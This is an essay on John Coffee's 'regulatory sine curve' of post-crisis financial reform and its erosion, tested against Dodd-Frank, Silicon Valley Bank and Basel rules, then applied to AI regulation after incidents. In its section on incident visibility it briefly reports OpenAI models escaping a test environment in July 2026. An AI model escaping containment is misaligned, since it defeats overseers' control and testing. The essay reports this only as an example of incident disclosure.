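# John Coffee's regulatory sine curve and what it predicts for AI regulation after incidents

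## Why Coffee expected financial reform to follow crashes and then weaken

The regulatory sine curve is a proposed pattern in which legislatures pass strict financial rules only after a crash, and the industry then weakens them once the public stops paying attention. John C. Coffee Jr., a law professor at Columbia University, named the pattern in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), an article in the *Cornell Law Review*. He was writing about finance, but his argument depends more on how groups organise than on anything peculiar to banks. It therefore also implies that strict rules will follow a serious artificial intelligence (AI) incident and later weaken. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm that becomes publicly known.

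Coffee's article follows two American laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, to make company accounts and audits more reliable. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the global financial crisis, largely to reduce systemic risk, the risk that one firm's failure spreads and brings down much of the financial system.

Coffee places both laws in a series that begins with the South Sea Bubble of 1720. His earliest case, the Bubble Act, does not fit the pattern. He presents the Act, which barred new joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter, as an angry Parliament's answer to the crash. But it became law in June 1720, while share prices were still booming, and the South Sea Company supported it as a way to hold off competitors. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 fit much better. The 1929 crash led to them, though they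 passed only after Franklin Roosevelt took office. Coffee mostly credits the Pecora hearings, a Senate investigation of Wall Street that ran from 1932 to 1934 and kept the public furious. Other scholars had already noticed that reform follows crashes, but Coffee offered an explanation that also covered what happens afterwards.

### How the cycle works

Coffee's explanation starts from *The Logic of Collective Action*, in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that small, cohesive groups regularly beat large, scattered ones in politics, even when the large group has as much at stake. Suppose a rule would save ten million investors $100 each and cost ten banks $100 million each, so that each side has $1 billion at stake. No investor will hire a lobbyist over $100, and each will benefit if the rule passes, even if they did nothing to support it. Any one of the banks could spend several million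 dollars to defeat the rule and still come out ahead. Olson called a group like the investors a latent group, meaning that its members share an interest but have little reason to organise for it.

In his summary of *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee lists pension funds, unions and the lawyers who bring shareholder suits as groups that regularly represent investors. The financial industry has far more money than they do, and Coffee thought it could spend it more freely after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that lifted limits on corporate political spending. So in ordinary years the industry gets most of what it wants.

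After a crash, some politicians or advocates take on the work of organising a latent group themselves, because an angry public will now reward them for it. Coffee calls these people political entrepreneurs. He draws on the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in 1972 that only a crisis that captivates the public can overcome legislative inertia and the vetoes of interest groups. For a short time, the scattered majority acts like an organised one, and a law passes.

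Once the public's attention moves on, the political entrepreneur has less to gain, while the banks have as much at stake as before and now have a specific statute to attack. Coffee describes the decline as running from "increasingly equivocal implementation" through tepid enforcement to erosion by the legislature. This order makes sense because a statute such as Dodd-Frank leaves most of its detail to agencies, so the early fights are over the wording of rules that few voters will read. The lobbyists in those fights are often former regulators. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) expected their approach to be "friendly, helpful and well-informed", and expected no equally influential group to oppose them. A drop in enforcement cases attracts even less notice than a softened rule. An open vote to amend the statute is the most visible step and tends to come last.

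All of this is post-enactment erosion, in which legislators, agencies, courts or lax enforcement weaken a law after it passes. It differs from policy drift, in which a rule loses its effect because circumstances change while its text stays the same. Coffee also described something close to drift in his 2018 essay. American banks moved some derivatives trading into foreign subsidiaries, where the American regulator held that it had no jurisdiction.

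Coffee called the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan" because he thought it attracted less political support than other causes. Pension funds and unions have a clear reason to fight fraud, since their own members lose money to it. Limits on systemic risk, however, work by making banks lend more cautiously, which can reduce credit and jobs, so the groups that usually defend investors may side with the industry.

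### What sets the speed of the retreat

The securities laws of the 1930s and the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that kept commercial banks out of underwriting securities, stood largely untouched for about half a century. By Coffee's reckoning, Congress and the agencies began to trim Dodd-Frank after only a few years. By 2018, he had to explain why the earlier reforms had lasted so much longer if the same forces were at work in both periods.

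Coffee's explanation rests partly on whether the public could identify villains. The crash of 1929 produced vivid ones, and their misdeeds matched the reforms that Congress wanted to pass. After 2008 the public had only "a dim idea of who the villain was". Rules on systemic risk target imprudence more than crime, and nobody feels strongly about exactly how large a bank should be before it is supervised more closely. Coffee contrasts this with Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, after which no one could have asked Congress to repeal the regulation of mutual funds. The public did hate bailouts, but a bailout may be the soundest way to stop one bank's failure from spreading.

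The other large part of Coffee's explanation is that voters and politicians of both parties like easy credit. After 2008 the financial industry could argue that looser rules would mean more lending, an argument Coffee believed it did not have after 1929. He notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the quasi-public companies at the centre of the mortgage market, escaped abolition despite "very culpable behavior" because most of Congress wanted mortgage lending to continue. Dodd-Frank also threatened entrenched practices such as bonus pay, which gave bankers a personal reason to resist.

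His last condition is control of the legislature by one party, which he uses to explain most of the difference between the United States and Europe. A single American party can capture Congress, so Democrats pass reform after a crisis and it dies "by a thousand cuts" under Republicans. The European Union has no party that operates across the whole continent, and no single election can reverse the European Commission's direction. A lobbyist gains a great deal by persuading the American president or the leaders of the majority party, but persuading the French prime minister is not enough to change EU policy. Coffee inferred that fragmented power slows both reform and its reversal. As he saw it in 2018, the European Union had perhaps done less than the United States after the crisis but had reversed far less of its reform, and it was planning to strengthen enforcement while American agencies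 cut back.

Coffee's conditions are plausible, but one-party control fits his own chronology less well than the others. He dates the American turn away from stricter regulation to the JOBS Act of 2012, which eased the rules for smaller companies raising capital. It passed when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate and the White House. He also notes that the 2018 law that raised Dodd-Frank's size threshold for closer supervision had fairly bipartisan support. And the financial laws of the 1930s survived the election of 1952, which gave Republicans the presidency and both chambers. One-party control may speed up a retreat, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The appeal of easy credit explains the bipartisan votes better than one-party control does.

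Coffee closed the 2018 essay by allowing that the curve might be slower in Europe, so that the movement toward deregulation there "may just be beginning". He called this the most ominous possibility. The warning is reasonable, but it creates a further difficulty for the theory, because any law that still stands can then count as one that has not eroded yet.

### Romano's ratchet

Coffee wrote partly against a group of legal scholars who agree that financial reform follows crashes but worry that it lasts, whereas he worried that it weakens. The leading figure among them is Roberta Romano of Yale Law School, who calls her theory the iron law of financial regulation. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), she argues that Congress legislates in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, so it adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly.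 Since financial markets keep changing, the laws are bound to contain mistakes, and the American system of checks and balances makes those mistakes very hard to remove. This produces a regulatory ratchet, in which each crisis adds a layer of rules and the earlier layers remain.

According to the argument about haste, a member of Congress who wants to be re-elected has to be seen to act quickly. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that this benefits advocates who have old proposals ready. Her best example is the section of Sarbanes-Oxley that requires auditors to vouch for a company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and fraud in its accounts. Congress took this requirement from a 1991 banking law, and by her account nobody considered what it would cost public companies of every size.

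The argument about persistence rests on what political scientists call veto points. To repeal a statute, reformers need both chambers and the president, or a supermajority large enough to override him. In a 2011 post on Truth on the Market, Larry Ribstein, another critic of Sarbanes-Oxley, quoted a book he had written with Henry Butler to add that firms may also lack the motive to seek repeal. A crash can start a panic for regulation, but hardly anything starts a "deregulatory panic", and firms that have adapted to a rule may not think repeal is worth the lobbying. This directly contradicts Coffee's account, in which the industry never stops pushing to weaken the rules. Olson's theory allows for either, since repeal benefits every firm in the industry, including those that contributed nothing to the effort.

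Coffee replied that crisis laws do contain flaws, but that these are "usually quickly eliminated in the latter half of the cycle". He thought the greater danger was that too little reform would pass or survive. He and Romano both tested the claim of quick correction on the internal-controls section and reached opposite conclusions. Coffee stresses that the statute did not demand a full audit of those controls. The new accounting oversight board imposed one in 2004, companies protested, and he dates the board's relaxation of the rule to 2006, two years later. Romano counts eight years, from 2002 to 2010, when Congress finally exempted the smallest firms, and she adds that much of what the agencies did in between came in response to action, or threats of action, from Congress. Both counts are correct, but Coffee's ends at the first relief of any kind and Romano's at the first relief written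 into law, and neither scholar defines "quickly".

Romano also accused Coffee of trying to "have it both ways" by claiming that the administrative process both guts good laws and sensibly repairs bad ones. The objection is weaker than it looks, because steady pressure from industry would remove costly rules whether or not they were wise, and some of them would deserve to go. But it does reveal a gap in Coffee's mechanism, which includes nothing to stop the process once the mistakes are gone.

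Her objection to his use of Olson is more fundamental. She argues that organised groups sit on both sides of financial regulation. Unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all year round, not only after a crash. Business is divided too. Large and small companies split over Sarbanes-Oxley, and the banking, securities and futures industries fought one another over derivatives throughout the 1990s. This weakens Coffee's picture of investors with no voice in normal times, but it does less to weaken the claim about the political orphan, because he expected those same unions and funds to be unreliable on systemic risk.

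Evidence from after Dodd-Frank challenges that claim more strongly. Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small advocacy groups had opposed the financial industry with significantly more success than existing theories predict, partly by keeping attention on the subject. Coffee named one such group, Better Markets, but doubted that these groups had the money or standing to balance the industry. If a few dozen specialists can partly substitute for an aroused public, fading public attention may matter less than the curve implies.

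### Two disagreements, and a metaphor

Coffee and Romano disagree about both a fact and a value, and their articles often mix the two. The factual dispute is over whether crisis laws erode or persist. They hardly differ on how crises lead to new regulation. Romano's later work, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2025), links heavy media coverage of banking before a crisis law to legislators' incentive to pass something with a large regulatory impact, a claim Coffee could have accepted. They disagree about what happens afterward partly because they measure different things. Romano points to the length of the laws, noting that Sarbanes-Oxley is 66 pages long and Dodd-Frank 848, against 37 for Glass-Steagall. Coffee looks at rules never finished and cases never brought. Both may be right, since the body of law can grow while its rules lose force.

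The erosion of a reform can be a loss or a correction. Someone who thinks Dodd-Frank was a blunder would welcome its weakening. Coffee mostly treats erosion as a loss, but he conceded that Dodd-Frank's original threshold for closer supervision of a bank, $50 billion in assets, was probably too low, and thought the $250 billion that replaced it might be too high. He wrote of a "Goldilocks point" between too much regulation and too little, and admitted that it is never easy to find. The curve doesn't show where that point is, so someone has to estimate the costs and benefits of the particular rule.

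This dispute rests on a disagreement about democracy. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) reproduces a draft passage in which Coffee wrote that his opponents came close to asserting that "democracy is bad for corporate efficiency". Romano replied that he had it backwards. She proposed a sunset clause, under which a crisis law expires after five or six years unless Congress votes to renew it. Elected legislators would then decide in public, whereas Coffee was content to let officials make the repairs. Coffee feared that the industry would dominate the review. His own theory supports this fear, because the vote would come years after the public had lost interest.

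Coffee's sine curve is a metaphor. A mathematical sine curve has an equation, such as R(t) = R₀ + A sin(2πt/T), where R₀ is the middle level, A is the amplitude (how far the curve swings to either side) and T is the period (the time from one peak to the next). Coffee supplies none of these quantities, and he proposes no unit for measuring how strict regulation is, so the amplitude is undefined. Regulation in his cycle also tightens quickly and usually weakens slowly, whereas a sine curve rises and falls at the same pace.

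Regulation does not return to where it began, either. Coffee judged the trading, capital and leverage rules that remained in 2018 "clearly an improvement" on what existed before Dodd-Frank. In *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, Molk and Rowell object to images such as waves and pendulums because they treat regulation as either on or off. Earlier rules leave traces even after repeal, and later regulators know things that the first ones did not.

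The curve's lack of a fixed period matters most for forecasting. By Coffee's account, Parliament's restriction on companies lasted from 1720 until the Industrial Revolution and the coming of the railways, the laws of the 1930s held for about fifty years, and Dodd-Frank held for only a few. With a range that wide, a forecaster can use the curve to predict the direction of change but not when it will happen.

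## How well the pattern fits the record of financial regulation

The curve predicts which way rules move after a crisis, so the simplest test is to follow individual rules. Coffee treats section 956 of Dodd-Frank, on incentive pay at financial firms, as the clearest case of retreat. The section addressed the worry that a banker who collects a large bonus when a deal closes has little reason to care whether the deal later goes bad. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008, yet created a bonus pool of $5.33 billion and paid 124 people more than $3 million each.

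### Bankers' pay

Congress left the details to six agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and gave them nine months to write joint rules. The rules were to prohibit excessive incentive pay, discourage pay schemes that could cause a firm "material financial loss", and require firms to disclose to their regulators how they structured incentive pay.

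The agencies published a first proposal in April 2011. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets would have had to defer part of their executives' incentive pay and claw some of it back in certain cases. Deciding which other employees to cover was harder. A single trader can ruin a bank, as happened at Barings in 1995, but traders who faced these limits might leave for hedge funds. The proposal let each bank's board decide which employees below executive rank could cause a material loss. Coffee objected that a board has an obvious incentive to name too few.

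The agencies never adopted that version, and in 2016 they proposed another, which Coffee calls tougher in some respects and softer in others. Senior executives at the largest banks would have waited four years for 60 percent of their incentive pay. The rule would have defined the other "significant risk-takers", largely by how much they earned, instead of leaving that to the board as before. The agencies shelved the project after Donald Trump took office in 2017. In May 2024 several of them approved the 2016 text again, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, withdrew its approval in March 2025. The agencies have never adopted a final rule.

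Industry pressure explains much of this, but so does the design of the statute. Six agencies had to agree on one text, so any of them could hold it up. Romano argued that veto points make crisis laws hard to remove. Here they kept the law from taking effect, because veto points protect the status quo, and there is no rule until the agencies finish one. Section 956 remains on the books, as Romano would expect, but it has no effect, which fits Coffee's theory.

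Section 954 of the same Act, another pay provision, directed the SEC to make listed companies recover bonuses that executives had earned on the basis of misstated accounts. The SEC did adopt this rule, in October 2022, twelve years after the Act passed and long after most voters had stopped thinking about it. A change in the party that appointed the SEC's majority explains the adoption better than fading attention, which cannot account for it.

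### Rules that shrank but survived

Congress and the SEC have gradually exempted smaller companies from Section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley, the requirement for an audit of internal controls that Coffee and Romano disagreed about. Congress exempted the smallest firms in 2010 and, through the JOBS Act, many newly listed ones in 2012. In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Large listed companies still have to pay for the audit. Coffee thought it too costly for small firms, so this case shows a crisis rule being narrowed but is poor evidence that the public lost anything.

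The Volcker Rule is more contentious. It bars banks from owning hedge funds and from proprietary trading, which means trading for their own profit instead of for customers. Lobbying delayed it until July 2015. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with under $10 billion in assets, and in 2019 regulators dropped the rule's original presumption that any position a bank held for less than 60 days was proprietary. But a House bill to repeal the rule failed in the Senate, and the ban is still law. Coffee also doubted that speculative trading at banks would return to its old level, because the highly paid traders had already left for hedge funds. If he is right, weakening the rule did not undo its effect on the industry.

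Courts can remove a rule abruptly. Dodd-Frank authorised the SEC to let shareholders put their own candidates for director on a company's ballot, and the SEC wrote a rule to do so. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the SEC had not properly weighed the rule's costs and benefits. Coffee cites this as proof of what an organised group can do, although he also believed that the rule would have pushed banks towards more risk.

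The asset threshold for close supervision is one measure of the retreat. Dodd-Frank subjected banks with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter capital and leverage limits and to stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which by Coffee's estimate released about two dozen banks. Consumer prices had risen by roughly 15 percent since 2010, so adjusting for inflation would have raised the threshold only to about $58 billion. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply the stricter standards to banks with assets above $100 billion.

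Coffee doubted the higher threshold partly because Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, fell between the two thresholds when Bank of America bought it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Five years later Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a bank of that size, failed. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and held the deposits of many technology start-ups. It had put much of the deposit money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold.

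Coffee published his theory more than a decade before this failure, so he could not have chosen the case to fit it. How well the case fits the theory depends on whether the rollback contributed to the failure and whether the failure started a new cycle.

The main evidence on why Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed is the review that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, released in April 2023. Barr put the most direct blame on SVB's managers, who had neglected basic interest-rate and liquidity risks. He also faulted supervisors for missing the scale of the problem and then failing to make the bank fix it. He concluded that the Federal Reserve's looser rules after the 2018 law, together with a less assertive style of supervision, had hindered effective supervision. Under the older rules, SVB would have had to hold more liquid assets, and in December 2022 it would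 have been about 9 percent short of the requirement.

This supports Coffee's worry about mid-sized banks, with some reservations. Barr had helped design Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official, so he was not a neutral judge of its rollback. The stress tests of the time also focused on recessions with falling interest rates, so they might not have revealed SVB's weakness even if the bank had taken them every year.

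After SVB failed, Congress held hearings but passed no law to tighten bank regulation. In July 2023 the banking agencies proposed higher requirements for capital, the shareholder money that absorbs a bank's losses. The proposal was only partly a response to SVB, because it would have put into effect the last part of a 2017 international agreement, known as the Basel III endgame. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), it would have raised required capital by 9 percent for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The banks fought it publicly, including with television advertisements, and the agencies never adopted it.

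On 19 March 2026 the agencies, now under Trump's appointees, issued what *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes as a second full attempt at the Basel rule. The new rule alone would raise required capital for the largest banks by 1.6 percent, but together with three other recent changes it would leave their requirement 6 percent lower than in November 2025. Banks in SVB's class would have to count most unrealised losses on bonds they hold for sale. That would raise their requirement by 2.6 percent, but other parts of the package would more than offset the increase, for a net cut of 5.6 percent. Counting these losses addresses one of SVB's weaknesses, but most of SVB's losses were on bonds it had said it would hold to maturity, which the change does not cover.

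By late 2026 part of this package was final. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve voted 6-1 in September to change its stress tests, partly by averaging results over two years. On 1 December, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the Basel rules. It was also considering adjusting the fixed dollar thresholds in its regulations every five years. Such an adjustment is not necessarily erosion, because a fixed threshold covers more banks as prices rise, making an unchanged rule stricter. But the banks wanted the thresholds to follow economic growth, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026), and that would normally raise them faster than inflation would.

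Regulation after SVB moved in the direction Coffee would expect, but without first reaching the curve's peak. No strict law passed, and stricter rules were proposed but never adopted. Coffee could answer that the shock was too small to hold the public's attention, since the government protected every depositor and no recession followed. That is plausible, but he never says how bad a crisis has to be to produce reform, so this explanation can only be given after the fact. Divided control of Congress in 2023 and the change of president in 2025 explain the outcome at least as well.

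### Counting crises and laws

Coffee's 2018 essay covers five areas, which he selected because deregulation there may have gone too far. It leaves out provisions that have held up better, such as the requirement to put many standard derivatives through clearing houses. Cases chosen this way can show that erosion happens and how it works, but measuring how often it happens requires a list of crises or laws chosen without regard to their outcomes.

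The history of financial regulation gives the strongest support to the claim that crashes lead to new rules. Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, reviewed three hundred years of English and American history and found that most major securities rules came right after crashes. He lists six periods of falling prices in England between 1720 and the early 1770s, and Parliament considered new regulation during or soon after five of them. New York's law of 1792 followed that year's crash. The telegraph and the telephone, by contrast, produced no burst of new rules. Banner calls the pattern a general trend with exceptions in both directions, and he does not calculate a rate.

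His explanation is simpler than Coffee's and does not rely on political entrepreneurs. The public has always distrusted speculators, but while prices rise, too many people are making money for that distrust to matter. When prices fall, those people stop defending the market.

Hail's *Corporate scandals and regulation* finds a similar pattern in a much larger sample, with over 2,000 episodes of corporate scandal in 26 countries over more than 200 years. Waves of scandal help predict later waves of regulation, but regulation also helps predict later scandals. Neither Coffee nor Banner would lead one to expect this second result. Perhaps new rules create new ways to break them, or expose misconduct that was already there.

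Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, tested the claim that Congress passes major financial laws only when crises arise. They ranked American financial laws by importance, using a citation method like the one search engines use to rank web pages. The claim fitted securities laws strongly and banking laws far less. This is a difficulty for Coffee's theory, because systemic risk is mainly a banking problem.

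*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) found a closer link between crises and legislation in banking. Romano took twenty-five statutes, passed between 1927 and 2010, from the FDIC's list of important banking laws. She classed a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during, or within two years after, the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991, or the global financial crisis. By her dates, Congress passed at least one important banking law in 10 of the 21 crisis-period years (48 percent) and in 12 of the other 63 (19 percent). Her regression coefficient for this gap, 1.35, means that the odds of such a law were about 3.9 times (e^1.35) as high in a crisis-period year.

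So crises make banking laws more likely, but fifteen of the twenty-five came in ordinary times. Romano also finds that the crisis-driven laws cluster in time more than would be expected by chance. This adds little, because she defines those laws by the years in which they fall, which makes clustering almost inevitable.

Coffee's claim is about strict laws, and Romano's results on strictness support him more. The crisis-driven statutes contained an average of 1,220 restrictive words, such as "shall" and "prohibited", compared with 339 in the others. They also had nearly three times as many conditional terms, such as "unless", which she uses to measure complexity. But the crisis group has only ten laws, so a very long one like Dodd-Frank raises the average considerably, and Romano concedes that a long law can also loosen rules.

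Regulation also grew at very different rates around different crises. Restrictive words in federal banking regulations increased by about 12 percent a year around the Depression and 11 percent around the global financial crisis, but by only 2.4 percent around the savings and loan crisis. Yet the savings and loan crisis destroyed more than 2,000 institutions, compared with fewer than 500 in the global financial crisis, and Congress passed six laws in response. Romano finds no fully satisfactory explanation for the difference. Coffee's emphasis on villains does not explain it either, since the savings and loan crisis had a notorious villain in Charles Keating, who went to prison.

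Some legal scholars deny that crises are the main driver of financial law. They argue that close elections, a bank megamerger and a pandemic have all set off major legislation, and that it is nearly impossible to predict which events will do so. Some of these examples don't contradict Coffee, because his claim concerns strict reform. The 1998 merger of Citicorp and Travelers, for instance, pushed Congress to loosen regulation by repealing much of Glass-Steagall a year later. The point about prediction is harder to answer, and SVB supports it. The scholars also argue that the coalitions behind financial laws are temporary and sometimes break up during the debate. If so, a new law may soon have few organised defenders, which would make it easier to erode.

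### The missing count of erosion

Counts of new laws provide very little evidence of what happens to those laws later. Romano's word counts are the closest to a direct test of the sine curve, and she considers them inconsistent with it. The number of restrictive words in federal banking regulations rose from 363 at the start of the Depression to 29,288 at the start of the global financial crisis. The largest dip came in the late 1990s, and the total passed its earlier peak within three years of the low point.

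This rules out a full return to the starting level, but her measure would miss most of the cases of erosion above. Changing "$50 billion" to "$250 billion" doesn't remove any instance of "shall", and the agencies never adopted a rule under section 956, so there was no rule text to remove. Her data also end in 2015, before the main rollback.

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covers ten famous booms and busts from the South Sea Bubble onwards, including enforcement and supervision as well as the text of laws. Governments generally loosened regulation during the boom and tightened it after the crash, and the new rules did not always survive the next boom. For example, Parliament repealed the Bubble Act at the height of the 1825 bubble. The Swedish banking crisis of the 1990s fitted the pattern least.

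These histories are the best support for a full cycle, but Dagher drew his cases mostly from a list of the greatest financial bubbles. All of them ended in a crash, so his sample could not include a country that kept its rules through a boom and avoided one. His account also suggests different timing from Coffee's. If rules weaken because credit is booming, and not simply because voters have forgotten the last crisis, the state of the economy should predict a rollback better than the number of years since the law passed.

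Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026), in *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*, avoided that selection problem by recording 21 features of banking regulation in 18 advanced economies from 1946 to 2020, whether or not a crisis occurred. They found 279 loosenings and 107 tightenings. Most of this imbalance comes from a single long cycle, in which governments kept banks under heavy controls after the Second World War, added more in some countries, and then lifted them from the 1970s onwards. That makes it weaker evidence of erosion than it first appears. None of the 18 countries had a systemic banking crisis between the war and 1974, so the early tightening was not a response to a recent crisis.

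Britain in the 1970s looks much more like Coffee's cycle. It abolished credit controls in 1971, a property boom and a banking crisis followed, and it brought some controls back in late 1973. But Grimm and colleagues code each restriction as either in force or lifted, so their data cannot show how often regulators weaken a restriction without lifting it.

The first half of the curve therefore has better support, though in a milder form than Coffee gave it. Crises make strict financial laws more likely, especially in securities, but Congress also acts without a crisis and sometimes does nothing after a serious failure. For the second half, the cases leave little doubt that some crisis rules erode, and research on congressional votes has linked the industry's lobbying and donations to legislators who switched to its side. It is still unknown how often crisis rules erode. To find out, researchers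 would have to list a law's main provisions when it passes and check, perhaps ten years later, which ones regulators had tightened, kept, loosened or never put into effect.

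## Applying the argument to AI regulation

Coffee's theory implies three predictions about AI regulation, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right. Legislatures will pass little binding law before a serious AI incident. After one, they will pass a burst of strict laws. Once the public stops paying attention, legislators, agencies and courts will weaken them.

The claim about early inaction would fail if strict rules bound the largest developers before any serious incident. The claim about a burst of regulation would fail if a serious incident led to no strict law within, say, two years, the window Romano used for banking statutes. Someone has to define "serious" in advance, or the theory's defenders could dismiss the incident as not serious enough, as they could after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The claim about weakening would fail if agencies were still enforcing the law's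 main provisions ten years later. It would also be in doubt if the rules weakened while the public was still watching closely, since fading attention could not then be the cause.

The forecast is an inference from Coffee's theory, not his own claim. Nobody else appears to have applied his curve to AI by name. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, come closest. They cite Coffee, use financial crises to study how Congress handles harms that may be years away, and conclude that it will usually legislate too little against them. A rule imposes costs now, but legislators can't easily claim credit for a crisis it prevents. Senate procedure is another obstacle. Dodd-Frank passed the Senate 60 to 39, with exactly the votes needed to overcome a filibuster, even though a global crisis had just occurred and Democrats had an unusually large majority. Gould and Van Loo extend the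 lesson to AI, biotechnology and climate change, but they defend it in detail only for finance and call the other cases "at least partially analogous".

Paech (2026), in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, compares current AI rule-making with financial regulation before 2008. In both fields, he argues, firms operate across borders where national supervisors cannot follow them, products change faster than statutes, and firms know far more than the officials who oversee them. Before 2008, a $60 trillion "shadow banking" sector did much of what banks do, almost entirely unseen by regulators. Paech sees a similar danger in AI, where developers' disclosures about how their systems work are partial, late or missing. He also thinks governments are already loosening their AI rules, citing the European Union's decision to postpone its toughest obligations.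 Coffee's curve also predicts loosening, but of rules passed in response to a crisis, and the EU had not passed its rules in response to an AI disaster.

Some numerical evidence also suggests that lawmakers do not wait for an incident. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* reports that AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month to 1.00 a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when news coverage of AI was unusually positive. But Coffee's claim is about strict measures, and a count of events does not show how strict the measures were.

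### How far AI resembles finance

Coffee's account of interest groups applies well to AI. Rules for the most capable AI systems would fall on a few very large developers, which can coordinate easily and afford lobbyists. The people these rules would protect are a latent group that includes nearly everyone. The subject is also highly technical. Gould and Van Loo list four things legislators would have to guess: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, whether a rule would reduce it, and whether the rule would create another danger. Each guess gives opponents an argument for delay, and legislators with few expert staff get much of their information from the industry.

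Policy drift is probably a bigger problem in AI than in banking. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models below that threshold, where the law doesn't apply. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more of the ordinary models exceed it. The law could eventually cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, even if nobody lobbied for that result.

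The AI industry, however, looks less united than the banks Coffee described. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed him a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Such support may not last. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how, within fifteen months, Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Gould and Van Loo also point out that firms sometimes support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. A divided industry makes some regulation more likely, but not necessarily strict regulation. Romano found similar divisions in finance, so the two industries differ in degree.

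AI also has advocacy groups in place before its first large disaster, whereas the financial advocacy group Better Markets was founded only after the 2008 crisis. If Ziegler and Woolley are right about how much such groups achieved after Dodd-Frank, an AI law might have capable defenders from the start.

Public attention may last longer too, because people use AI at work and worry about its effect on their jobs. But general interest in AI may not protect a particular safety rule. The Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now* discusses a statement in which hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures urged policymakers to act. The statement's first concrete warning was about job losses, not cyberattacks or military misuse. A public that cares mainly about jobs might not notice if an agency dropped a requirement to test models.

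Governments' security interests could either strengthen AI regulation or weaken it. A government that fears what an enemy could do with a model has a reason to control it even when voters have lost interest. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the international AI race has made holding back on regulation a patriotic duty. If so, the pursuit of national advantage could give politicians of both parties a reason to loosen the rules, as easy credit did in finance. Regulators may also find it harder to agree on a goal. Paech notes that financial supervisors could at least agree on stability after 2008, while digital regulators have to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation against one another.

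The cycle can start only if the public sees what went wrong and whom to blame. A bank failure is obvious, but an AI system's part in a cyberattack could stay unclear for months, and the developer, the company that deployed the system and the person who used it could blame one another. The public might not hear of an incident unless the developer disclosed it, as OpenAI did after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

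The most serious difference is that the first large AI incident might be irreversible. Financial crises do terrible damage, but societies recover and can rewrite the rules before the next one. If the first AI disaster were a pandemic engineered with a model's help, or a system that nobody could shut down, a strict law passed afterwards might come too late to matter.

### Preparing for an incident or waiting for one

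Anyone who accepts the forecast has a reason to draft laws now, because the period in which a strict law can pass will be short. Some AI safety advocates want detailed proposals ready for a "warning shot", an incident that alarms the public but leaves society able to respond. They worry that hurried legislators will otherwise pass a law that sounds tough but does harm, such as one that strictly limits the release of models but leaves companies free to train more powerful ones. Advocates disagree even about this example, because limits on release would reduce developers' revenue and perhaps slow their training, but would also leave fewer chances to learn how weaker models go wrong in ordinary use.

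Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, takes the same approach to a different event, a collapse in AI investment. He explicitly limits his scope to over-investment, excluding other AI crises such as a national security incident. He proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud and passing a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would separate building models from running data centres. He also proposes banning surveillance-based targeted advertising and worker surveillance, though neither ban would do much to prevent another investment crash. This is close to Romano's complaint that advocates use crises to pass proposals they already had. However, Ramzanali wants policymakers to debate his ideas before a crash, which would partly answer her objection to haste.

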